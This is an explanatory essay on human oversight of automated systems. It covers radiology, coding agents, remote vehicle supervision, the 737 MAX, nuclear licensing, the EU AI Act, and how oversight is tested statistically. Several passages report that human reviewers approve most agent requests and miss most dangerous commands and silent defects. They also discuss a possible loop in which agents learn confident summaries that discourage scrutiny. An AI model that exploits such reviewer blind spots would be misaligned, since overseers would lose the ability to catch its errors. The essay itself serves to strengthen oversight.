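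Experience helps, but how much it helps varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated brain scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a false finding. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias.

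The form of the advice may matter more. A reader can accept a verdict in place of their own judgement, but uses a risk score mostly to decide how hard to look. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists readier to suspect cancer where it was common and slower to suspect it where it was rare. The radiologists also got some feedback, because follow-up tests showed whether each woman they recalled had cancer. In the heart-sound experiment, participants were not told which answers were right.

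Nobody has tested these features separately, but other screening studies suggest that the workflow matters. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that using AI to sort mammograms preserved cancer detection and reduced recalls by 11 per cent. When AI replaced one reader's vote, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90 per cent rise, depending largely on how each programme resolved disagreements and set the AI's threshold.

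The Swedish workflow is still weak when the AI gives a low score to a mammogram that shows cancer, because only one radiologist reads it and the score gives that radiologist reason to expect no cancer. AI-supported screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see, while standard screening found 40. That difference could be chance, but if the AI consistently underrated one type of cancer, the problem would be hard to spot in overall detection figures.

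### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as planning a change to a program, editing the files and testing the result. The person overseeing it may approve individual steps or check the finished work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect and failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a silent defect and passed them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

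Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the compulsory check, but what they did often could not have revealed the defect. For example, one program left out refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code would not necessarily expose this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

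In 40 cases participants tested something the task's requirements made relevant, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. Two other fixes did not follow this sequence. Most of the failures therefore happened before participants had any evidence of the defect, so telling them to pay more attention to their test results would have helped in only a few cases.

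People who missed a defect were usually confident, rating themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. A supervisor could learn more from how long a task took, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Fixing a defect itself takes time, however, so the difference does not show that slower reviewers are better.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

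Reviewing an agent's individual actions appears to be harder still. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. This rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if 97 per cent were harmless. The blog Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, about 14 per cent, while an automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent.

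The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain that fall, but rest breaks would not solve most of the problem, because even fresh testers missed five dangerous commands in six. Anthropic published the results to justify letting its software approve more actions without asking. A fair comparison would also need to count the harmless commands that people and the classifier each blocked. However, Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a single command.

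Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions a web-browsing agent had made. The 12 participants found errors faster than with the existing display, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

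Oversight can still reduce harm. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines web pages designed to manipulate people, for example into buying extras. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they tended to watch only what the agent was doing, and some missed manipulated options in tabs the agent had not opened.

### Whether agents erode the skills that oversight needs

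Mitchell and colleagues take Bainbridge's irony further, arguing that current AI agents actively damage the abilities their overseers need, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper presents no new data, and the evidence is stronger for some parts of the argument than for others.

Mitchell and colleagues' claim that agents are hard to oversee is well supported. Agents produce long records faster than people can read them, and users have to approve steps while trying to get their own work done. They cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a qualitative study co-written by one of them. It found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment show how damaging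 that second assumption can be.

It is less clear that people get worse at overseeing as they do more of it. The Anthropic testers got worse over a session, but Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved, fixing 28 per cent of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 per cent in the next three. They saw their results between the two sets of tasks, which may have taught them what to look for, although practice could also explain the gain. Everyday users seldom get such feedback, because a silent defect may not surface for months.

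The evidence is weakest for a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing essays is different from overseeing automation, and a measurement made during use does not show permanent harm. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors. This evidence is more relevant, though the missed errors could reflect a habit of deferring rather than a lost skill.

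Dissanayake and colleagues' participants who often delegated work to agents were no better or worse at fixing silent defects than those who seldom did. Python skill made more difference, with beginners fixing 17 per cent of them and advanced programmers 57 per cent. So if long use of agents weakens programming skill, it should weaken oversight too. A convincing test would follow developers for a year or more, measure how well they find faults without AI, and compare those who had started using agents with those who had not.

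Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signals such as user approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that discourage scrutiny, and overseers would then check even less. Each step is plausible, but the paper proposes the loop only as a possibility and does not measure it.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and reply that a search engine gives the user a page to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions in a plan that keeps changing. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but not that people cannot learn to do it. People improved between the two rounds of Python tasks, which suggests that they can learn, at least when somebody shows them what they missed.

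Their proposed remedies include having users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. In the heart-sound experiment, published three months later, this did not protect physicians from bad advice. Schlicker and colleagues note that it might still help preserve diagnostic skill, though it would take extra time. A hospital could therefore have reason to require this step as practice, but could not yet count on it as a safeguard against a failing AI.

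## Writing an oversight requirement that can be checked

A requirement that "a human shall supervise the vehicles" is almost impossible to fail. A company can meet it by putting someone in front of a screen, even if that person has no time to act or does not know what they are allowed to do. Overseers miss many faults even in good conditions, so a useful requirement must be precise enough for a tester to show that a particular arrangement does not work.

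ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard on writing requirements, lists verifiability among the qualities a requirement should have. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, point out that engineers have mature methods for deriving safety, security and privacy requirements but nothing comparable for human oversight. Their method compares what the system does with the role each person plays, identifies outcomes that nobody both understands and controls, and turns each gap into a requirement. In a user study, experts rated the resulting requirements higher on average than those from a conventional method on six of seven measures. Most participants were students, and no company has tried the method on a real project.

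### The parts of the requirement

Suppose one remote supervisor looks after ten driverless vehicles. When an obstacle blocks a vehicle's lane, the vehicle asks for permission to cross the centre line, and it asks 20 seconds before it would have to stop in traffic. The table shows how "a human shall supervise" might be rewritten as a checkable requirement for this task. All the details are illustrative.

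| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The vehicle sends a request when an obstacle blocks its lane and the only way round crosses the centre line |
| Information shown | Live video ahead and behind, the planned path, any oncoming traffic the sensors detect, and the seconds remaining |
| Time | At least 99 per cent of requests get an answer within 20 seconds |
| Permitted actions | Approve the path, refuse it, or send the vehicle to the kerb |
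| Discretion | The supervisor may refuse for any reason, but may approve only if the video shows the oncoming lane clear for the whole manoeuvre |
| Authority | The supervisor needs nobody's agreement to refuse a request or take a vehicle out of service |
| Workload | One supervisor has at most ten vehicles and no other duties |
| No response | The vehicle pulls in to the kerb before it reaches the obstacle, stops, and alerts a second supervisor |

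A tester can check most of these with a stopwatch, a recording or a staged obstacle. The supervisor still needs some judgement to decide what counts as "clear", for example if a cyclist is waiting at a side road, but can refuse when in doubt. The reactor crews who overlooked the caution about safety injection were not told as plainly that the choice was theirs.

The trigger limits what the requirement covers. If the vehicle mistakes a fallen tree for a shadow, it sends no request and the supervisor has nothing to answer. If a company also expects the supervisor to notice faults the vehicle has not reported, it needs a separate requirement with its own trigger and time limit. This second requirement would probably be much harder to meet.

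Authority can exist on paper but not in practice. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, argues that AI systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them. An employer could also penalise supervisors for refusing requests. A tester could look for this by comparing how managers treat supervisors who refuse many requests and those who refuse few.

### Why a supervisor who is mostly idle answers late

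Suppose each vehicle sends six requests an hour and each request takes the supervisor 18 seconds. Ten vehicles then send 60 requests an hour, which keep the supervisor busy 30 per cent of the time. A manager might conclude that one person can easily cope.

But if requests arrive at random, about three in ten will arrive while the supervisor is dealing with another. A request that takes 18 seconds to handle can wait only 2 seconds if the vehicle must have an answer within 20. Most requests that have to wait will therefore miss the limit, because the supervisor usually has more than 2 seconds of work left on the earlier one.

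Queueing theory gives the exact share of requests that meet the two-second limit. Let λ be the number of requests per second (1/60) and ρ the proportion of time the supervisor is busy (0.3). If every request takes the same time to handle, the chance of waiting no more than t seconds is (1 − ρ)e^(λt), provided t is shorter than the handling time. For t = 2 this is 0.7 × e^(1/30), or about 0.72. The other 28 per cent of requests, about 17 an hour, miss the limit.

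The table compares some ways of improving this.

| Arrangement | Requests that miss the limit |
|---|---|
| As described | 28% |
| Five vehicles instead of ten | 14% |
| Two supervisors sharing the ten vehicles | 3% |
| Each request takes 9 seconds instead of 18 | 0.8% |
| The limit is 60 seconds instead of 20 | 0.4% |

Only the last two meet the 99 per cent requirement, and both have drawbacks. Supervisors who must answer in 9 seconds may check the video less carefully. A vehicle travelling at 30 mph covers about 270 metres in 20 seconds but 800 metres in a minute, so its sensors may not detect the obstacle early enough for a 60-second limit. It might be better for the vehicle to pull in before contacting the supervisor.

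Adding vehicles has the opposite effect. With twenty, the supervisor would still be idle 40 per cent of the time, but 57 per cent of requests would miss the limit.

These figures assume that every request takes exactly 18 seconds. If handling times average 18 seconds but vary a lot, many requests will take longer than 20 seconds even when nobody else is waiting. With an exponential distribution, a common model for telephone calls, 46 per cent would miss the limit. Requests may also arrive together, such as when a flood closes a road. If all ten vehicles send requests at once, the last will wait three minutes for an answer.

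The calculation also shows why the part of the requirement that covers no response is so important. With 17 late answers an hour, pulling in to the kerb is part of normal service rather than a rare emergency measure, and the company would have to show that the vehicles can do it safely that often.

### An assumed response on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 18 seconds in this example is an assumption about a person, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how people can come to treat such an assumption as fact. The aircraft had flight control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

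In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, the pilots would recognise the problem and start correcting it within about four seconds. Partly for this reason, it rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". According to the US House transport committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic.

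The NTSB reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) that Boeing had tested its assumption by reproducing in a simulator the movement MCAS would cause. The tests did not include the sensor fault that triggered MCAS on the accident flights. That fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and produced alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The pilots had to work out the cause from several alarming symptoms, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

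The NTSB recommended that the FAA make Boeing reassess its assumptions, taking into account every alert the same fault could produce, and require the same for other airliners. It also wanted the FAA to work with human-factors experts on better methods of testing such assumptions. The FAA was free to reject these recommendations.

The FAA required changes to the MCAS software before it let the aircraft carry passengers again in the United States, in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It can activate only once each time the nose rises too high, and it cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can correct with the control column alone. The FAA also required new emergency procedures and simulator training, but the software changes do more because they leave a surprised pilot much less to correct.

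A similar mistake would be easy to make with the remote supervisor. An estimate of 18 seconds may be fair if a tester sends one request at a time over a perfect video link, but it could be far too short when three vehicles send requests at once and the picture keeps freezing.

### Nuclear plants that do not count on their operators

Designers can try to make an operator's response unnecessary instead of proving that it will come in time. Part 53, the new US licensing rules for nuclear plants, classifies a plant that relies on operators to limit an accident as an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" and one that does not as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026).

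To qualify as self-reliant, a plant must meet its safety limits and pass its risk assessment without any human action to limit an accident. Its designers must not assign any safety function to operator actions that the analysis credits. Its protection must not need manual operation when equipment fails, and no credible human error, whether an omission or a wrong action, may disable it. Its defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection, must not depend on any important human action.

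In its replies to public comments on the rule, the NRC (2026) explained that a plant's classification depends on whether it relies on the operator for safety, not on how autonomous it is. A highly automated reactor is therefore interaction-dependent if someone has to open one valve by hand during an accident. One commenter wanted software and digital controls to count as protection against human error. The NRC refused because it wanted "highly robust mechanisms", such as features inherent in the design.

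Operators at a self-reliant plant must still monitor the reactor continuously and be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they are working. They may also depart from the licence in an emergency, even though the safety analysis gives their actions no credit. This is consistent because the analysis covers only foreseen accidents, and an operator may still be useful in an unforeseen one. The NRC changed the wording on defence in depth to avoid discouraging designs in which operators add protection.

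The combination has a weakness. Because these operators should have little effect on safety, the NRC licenses them as a group instead of individually and does not require the regular medical examinations that other reactor operators must have. It does require training and examinations under programmes it has approved. But if an emergency called for a departure, the analysis would already have proved incomplete, and the operator's judgement could matter a great deal.

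### What both kinds of plant must specify

Part 53 also contains human-factors rules for both kinds of plant, and these cover many of the same parts as the vehicle requirement. Displays must show when the plant is approaching a limit and whether anyone has bypassed a safety system. They must also show directly whether important relief valves are open or closed. A more direct reading could have helped the crews Roth and colleagues studied, whose indicator showed a leaking valve as closed.

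Applicants must describe what people and automation will each do in normal operation and in emergencies, and assign every safety function to a person, to automation or to a design feature. Their staffing plans must explain how operators will get an engineer's help in situations that procedures and training do not cover. This supports operators' discretion in a practical way by giving them someone to consult as well as permission to decide.

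One commenter complained that these rules were open-ended and had no acceptance criteria. The NRC replied that rules covering every type of reactor could not include criteria specific to one design, and that it had put more detailed criteria in guidance for its reviewers. It also rejected a suggestion that it should review only the controls and displays. Some designers plan to give operators other jobs around the site, and even a well-designed alarm won't help an operator who is too far away to hear it.

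In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human-factors psychologists at the NRC, describe how an applicant can fill in the details. An analyst first works out what operators must perceive, decide and do in each task, and uses the results to design the displays, procedures and training. The applicant then has operators perform the tasks in realistic scenarios. For remotely operated reactors, they add that communications must keep working during emergencies, cyber disruptions and poor connections. The supervisor of the ten vehicles would also need communications that meet this requirement.

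### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures should be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

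Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the logs include response times, an inspector could use them to check how often an overseer answered too late.

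These articles deal with information, permitted actions and authority, but set no figures for response time or workload. Article 14 is fairly specific about what overseers must be able to do but leaves open how reliably they must do it, so McClune overstates the problem in complaining that nobody says exactly how to comply. Technical standards may help, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay to the high-risk rules gives the EU's standards bodies time to set out how providers can comply.

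The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that delayed the high-risk duties, came into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Cars have their own EU approval rules, so Articles 14 and 26 would not apply directly to the ten vehicles.

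The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their employees' knowledge of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. But Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that deployers of high-risk systems must still make sure their overseers are competent.

Many systems may escape these duties. The high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of a hiring system that could stay outside it indefinitely. Critics also fear that companies will rush risky systems to market before the deadline.

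### Humans who are part of a process and humans who correct it

"Oversight" can mean approving every decision or stepping in when one looks wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first kind of overseer to a gate and the second to a switch. The process cannot produce a decision without the first overseer's approval, but it runs by default under the second, who can stop or change it.

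The difference determines what happens when nobody responds. In the vehicle example the supervisor is a gate, because a vehicle that gets no answer does not cross the centre line. Suppose the company wants fewer vehicles pulling in to the kerb, so it lets them cross after 20 seconds unless the supervisor objects. The supervisor would then be a switch, even if the screen and staffing stayed the same. As a result, 28 per cent of crossings could begin before anyone had finished checking them.

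Baum and Laux nevertheless argue that human oversight is the role of the switch. Someone who has to click "approve" for every decision may do so without thinking, and is not an overseer merely because the process requires their approval. In Baum and Laux's view, an overseer must be prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They therefore think a capable switch can offer more protection than a gate who approves everything.

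That is true, but with a gate, inaction can be safe. The Act also uses gates. With some exceptions, Article 14 forbids anyone to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a crowd, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This does not refute Baum and Laux's distinction, because they do not claim to be interpreting the Act's terms. It does suggest that a requirement should specify which role is required instead of relying on the word "oversight".

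A person can also correct a system at different times, by setting limits beforehand, intervening while it is working, or reviewing its records later. For example, nobody can correct an emergency stop while it is happening, but an engineer can adjust how readily the vehicle brakes and revise the setting after studying recordings.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Baum, Laux and others, came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. Its framework organises oversight differently, separating it from the task being overseen and dividing it into three layers. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts.

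The framework includes a template for specifying who the overseers are, what signals they receive, what authority they have and how they intervene, with examples from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling in the template showed that two people shared the oversight and each might leave it to the other. The template is therefore more useful for finding missing parts of a requirement, while the distinction between gates and switches is better for deciding what the machine should do if nobody responds.

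One person may have both roles. The remote supervisor is a gate for crossings, but the company may also expect them to notice when a vehicle drives oddly. While they answer a request, they are not watching the other nine vehicles. Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent overseer at another level, such as someone who reviews recordings from the whole fleet. Such a review could reveal a recurring fault, but too late to prevent the first collision.

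### Ben Green's objection

All of this assumes that an oversight rule is worth having. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on overseeing government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, so the policies fail and also do harm. They make it seem acceptable to use flawed or controversial algorithms, and they let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the front-line staff who are supposed to catch the errors.

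Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned oversight works. Green also proposed that the public should be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

The Dagstuhl framework accepts much of this. It cites Green in warning that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control, and calls for clear roles and better ways to evaluate oversight. Evaluation answers Green's objection only if someone is willing to withdraw a system when its oversight fails. The framework also acknowledges that it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements.

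Baum and Laux's distinction suggests another reply. Green's objection is strongest against rules that merely require a person to be present, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight. But requiring effective oversight by law does not make people more capable. If no overseer could reliably spot a particular system's errors, the system could not comply, and a regulator would have to be prepared to say so.

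Human involvement can also work well. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Green could accept this result, since he asked for this kind of evidence. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether a company or agency should have to produce such evidence before using the system.

Part 53 already comes close to Green's position on this point. An applicant must show either that the plant is safe without its operators or that the applicant has planned and staffed for the actions the plant needs from them. A welfare agency that scores people for possible fraud could similarly be required to prove that its reviewers catch wrongful accusations. Even if they did, the agency would have to persuade the public that it should be scoring people at all.

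## Testing the operator's part and arguing for it in a safety case

A test supports a safety case only if an unsafe arrangement could fail it. Suppose the company with ten driverless vehicles tests a remote supervisor by sending only dangerous crossing requests, one at a time, and counting how many the supervisor refuses. This test would give a perfect score to a supervisor who refuses every request, and might give one to a supervisor who would miss the same hazards in normal work, after hundreds of harmless requests.

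A more demanding test would use people like those who will do the job, give them a realistic workload and include faults they do not expect. It would also mix safe requests with dangerous ones, and the testers would decide beforehand what counts as a pass. The US nuclear industry has a detailed procedure for such tests, called integrated system validation.

### A control room for twelve reactors

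*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), which engineers usually call NUREG-0711, sets out the criteria NRC staff use to review control rooms. It defines integrated system validation as using performance-based tests to find out whether hardware, software and people together meet their requirements and support safe operation. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) reports that five experts ranked 11 topics by how much regulators needed guidance on them and put integrated system validation first.

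NuScale, a US company that designs small reactors, wanted six operators to run 12 of them from one control room. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, its 2020 evaluation of the design, describes how the company tested this. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in a 2016 staffing test, two crews each worked through three scenarios with a very high workload. The full validation in 2018 covered normal running, faults and emergencies. It used 12 scenarios and three crews of six, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019).

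NuScale chose 22 participants for the test. Nine had held licences at commercial reactors, eight had other commercial or naval operating experience, and five were engineering graduates who had never operated a plant. This mix resembled the people the NRC expected to work in the control room. Testing only the best crews would have shown what was possible there, but not what a typical crew would do.

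NuScale's participants had nine weeks of classroom teaching and ten weeks in the simulator, followed by an examination. Under NUREG-0711, training should continue until performance stops improving, because otherwise the test partly measures how quickly people learn. The trainers must not rehearse the test scenarios. NuScale's testers worked from scripts so that, for example, every crew that telephoned "the turbine hall" got the same answer. In some scenarios the automation failed, and the crews had to notice this for themselves.

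The simulator closely matched the planned control room, apart from a few known differences. For example, two structural columns in the simulator sometimes blocked an operator's view of the displays. The NRC accepted this because it made the job harder, so a pass would still count.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

NuScale used some measures to decide whether the design passed, such as whether a crew completed an important task in time. It used others to help explain the results, such as questionnaires about workload and about what operators thought the plant was doing. When a workload score was high, the testers did not fail the design but interviewed the crew about what had made the task hard.

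The pass criteria came from equipment limits, licence conditions and the times assumed in the plant's risk assessment. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) lists three other possible bases: an existing system that people accept, norms from many earlier systems, and expert judgement. The remote supervisor's job is too new to have norms, so the company would need an engineering requirement, such as the distance in which an oncoming car can stop.

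Operators in service will vary more than those in a test, so the criteria need a margin. NuScale required crews to use no more than 75 per cent of the available time to finish the tasks that directly prevent core damage or a large release of radiation. For the two actions that mattered most to the risk assessment, no crew needed more than 28 per cent.

NUREG-0711 also calls for testers who have never belonged to the design team. NuScale used some of its designers, arguing that they knew what the control room was supposed to do and would see where it fell short. To limit bias, it added two independent observers, kept their original notes for later audit and sent any disagreement to senior managers. The NRC accepted this for a first-of-a-kind design. The notes are a better safeguard than the managers, who worked for NuScale, because an outsider can compare the notes with the final report.

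The crews made several errors, none of which affected safety. Under NuScale's own rule, a failure on any pass-or-fail measure was a top-priority problem, but NuScale moved one such problem, involving crew failures, to a lower category. NRC staff agreed after finding that the screens and controls had not contributed. That is reasonable if the aim is to approve the screens and controls, but to show in a safety case that crews will succeed, those failures have to be counted, whatever caused them.

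### How many trials a claim needs

NuScale planned for at least two crews to run each scenario. The NRC objected that this gave too few chances for problems to appear and too little assurance about real operation. NuScale replied that its reactors hardly depend on operators. The analysis of foreseen accidents credits no operator action, the plant stays safe for at least 72 hours without any, and an automatic protection system overrides most wrong commands. The risk assessment included only six actions in the control room, and each of the three crews would perform all six at least once.

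The NRC accepted the small sample for those reasons. It also acknowledged that so few trials were unlikely to reveal harmful actions that nobody called for, such as shutting a valve on the wrong reactor. The safety case therefore depended mostly on the design, with the crews' results as a check. A company whose safety case relies on its operators cannot make this argument and needs far more trials.

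The calculation is simple when nobody fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials for that chance to fall to 5 per cent or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The table also shows how many trials the tester needs if the plan allows one failure.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with at most one failure |
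|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Twenty successes in twenty trials show with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is at least about 86 per cent, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. With three successes in three trials, the lower bound is only about 37 per cent.

A short test can also reject good operators. People who fail only 1 time in 100 have a 25 per cent chance of failing at least once in 29 trials. A company might then be tempted to repeat the test until they pass. But operators who fail 1 time in 10 have about a 5 per cent chance of passing any one attempt, and a 21 per cent chance of passing at least one of five. The test plan therefore has to state what happens after a failure, and the safety case has to report every attempt.

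A realistic workload makes the required sample harder to collect. If 1 crossing request in 500 is dangerous, collecting 29 dangerous requests takes about 14,500 requests, or 242 hours at the supervisor's rate of 60 an hour. Testers could finish in an hour by making half of the requests dangerous, but the supervisor would soon learn to expect danger and catch hazards they would miss in service.

### Why the same person cannot supply all the trials

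The formula assumes that each trial is independent. Suppose that 1 supervisor in 10 never notices motorcycles and the other nine always do. If the company tests three supervisors with 100 motorcycles each, there is a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) that all three always notice them. The company would have 300 trials without a failure, apparently enough to claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, when the true rate across its staff is 1 in 10. More trials with the same three supervisors would not reveal the problem, so the company would have to test more people.

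Real differences between people are usually less extreme. Statisticians often allow for them by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is how strongly one person's results resemble each other. With ten supervisors, 30 trials each and r = 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 trials count as about 77 independent ones. With no failures, we can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 26. The correction is rough, especially when there are no failures to estimate r from, but it is much better than treating the trials as independent.

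Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau (2000), in *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors*, measured workload and awareness repeatedly during five kinds of emergency. The repeated measurements show how a crew's performance changes as an emergency develops, but they came from only eight crews, all from one Finnish plant.

Repeating a scenario has a similar limit. If thirty supervisors all spot the same motorcycle, that is good evidence that supervisors will spot that motorcycle, but little evidence that they will spot a cyclist in fog. Varying the hazards helps if the company chooses them from a defined range of conditions. Otherwise it cannot say which hazards the failure rate applies to.

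With few crews, random assignment can easily give one crew most of the hard scenarios. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues therefore advise testers to balance scenarios across crews and vary their order. They also warn that tests may leave out the conflict between safety and production. A supervisor can refuse a request in a simulator without consequences, but in service a refusal may hold up a bus full of passengers and annoy a manager.

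### Scoring a decision when several are defensible

These calculations require every trial to be scored as a success or a failure. Scoring is easy if the task is to refuse a crossing when a lorry is coming. It is harder if the lane is clear but a cyclist is waiting at a side road, because one competent supervisor might approve the crossing and another refuse it.

Testers can deal with this by agreeing on a set of acceptable actions before the test. In the cyclist example, they might accept a refusal, or an approval after the supervisor has watched the cyclist for a few seconds, but not an immediate approval. If they cannot agree even on a set, the requirement may need rewording.

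In *A Pilot Study Investigating the Effects of Advanced Nuclear Power Plant Control*, LeBlanc, Powers and colleagues (2015) tried a more detailed method in a reactor simulator. Experts chose a main goal for each scenario, divided it into subgoals and actions, and weighted each on a five-point scale. An observer marked them off as the crew worked. If the crew did something unexpected, or it was unclear whether an action had succeeded, the observer made a note to review the video later with an expert. This avoids penalising the crew for a good idea that the observer did not recognise.

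Weighted scores are better suited to comparing two control rooms than to supporting a safety claim, because a crew could score 95 per cent and still omit the one action that would have saved the reactor. Actions that can cause or prevent serious harm need their own pass-or-fail criterion.

An expert panel can judge the unexpected decisions, but its members may disagree. Suppose two experts review 100 decisions, each finds 90 acceptable, and they give the same verdict on 90. Most of this agreement could be chance, because two people who each accept nine decisions in ten at random would agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance:

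κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here the experts agree on only 5 of the 15 decisions that at least one of them criticised, and the company needs a panel for those 15. The experts should give their verdicts separately before discussing them. They should also see only what the operator could see, and not learn how the scenario ended. If they still disagree after discussion, the company can report the failure rate both with and without the disputed decisions counted as failures.

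Operators' reasons for their decisions provide further evidence. For example, a panel reviewing the seven reactor crews that left safety injection off could ask which of them had looked for a leak first. Testers can collect reasons by pausing the simulator or by interviewing the crew straight afterwards. A pause may prompt operators to notice something they had missed, and in an interview they may make their reasoning sound more orderly than it was. Comparing their account with the recording of what they checked reduces both problems.

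To find out whether operators can tell when to depart from a procedure, testers can use pairs of scenarios that look alike at first. In one, a leak causes low pressure and the written step is right, while in the other, the crew's own cooling causes it and the step is wrong. A crew that always follows the procedure, or always departs from it, gets half the scenarios right.

Suppose operators depart from a procedure step in 16 of the 20 scenarios where it is wrong and in 2 of the 20 where it is right. Their sensitivity, d′, is z(0.8) − z(0.1), or about 2.1. If they departed from it in 16 of the 20 scenarios of each kind, d′ would be zero.

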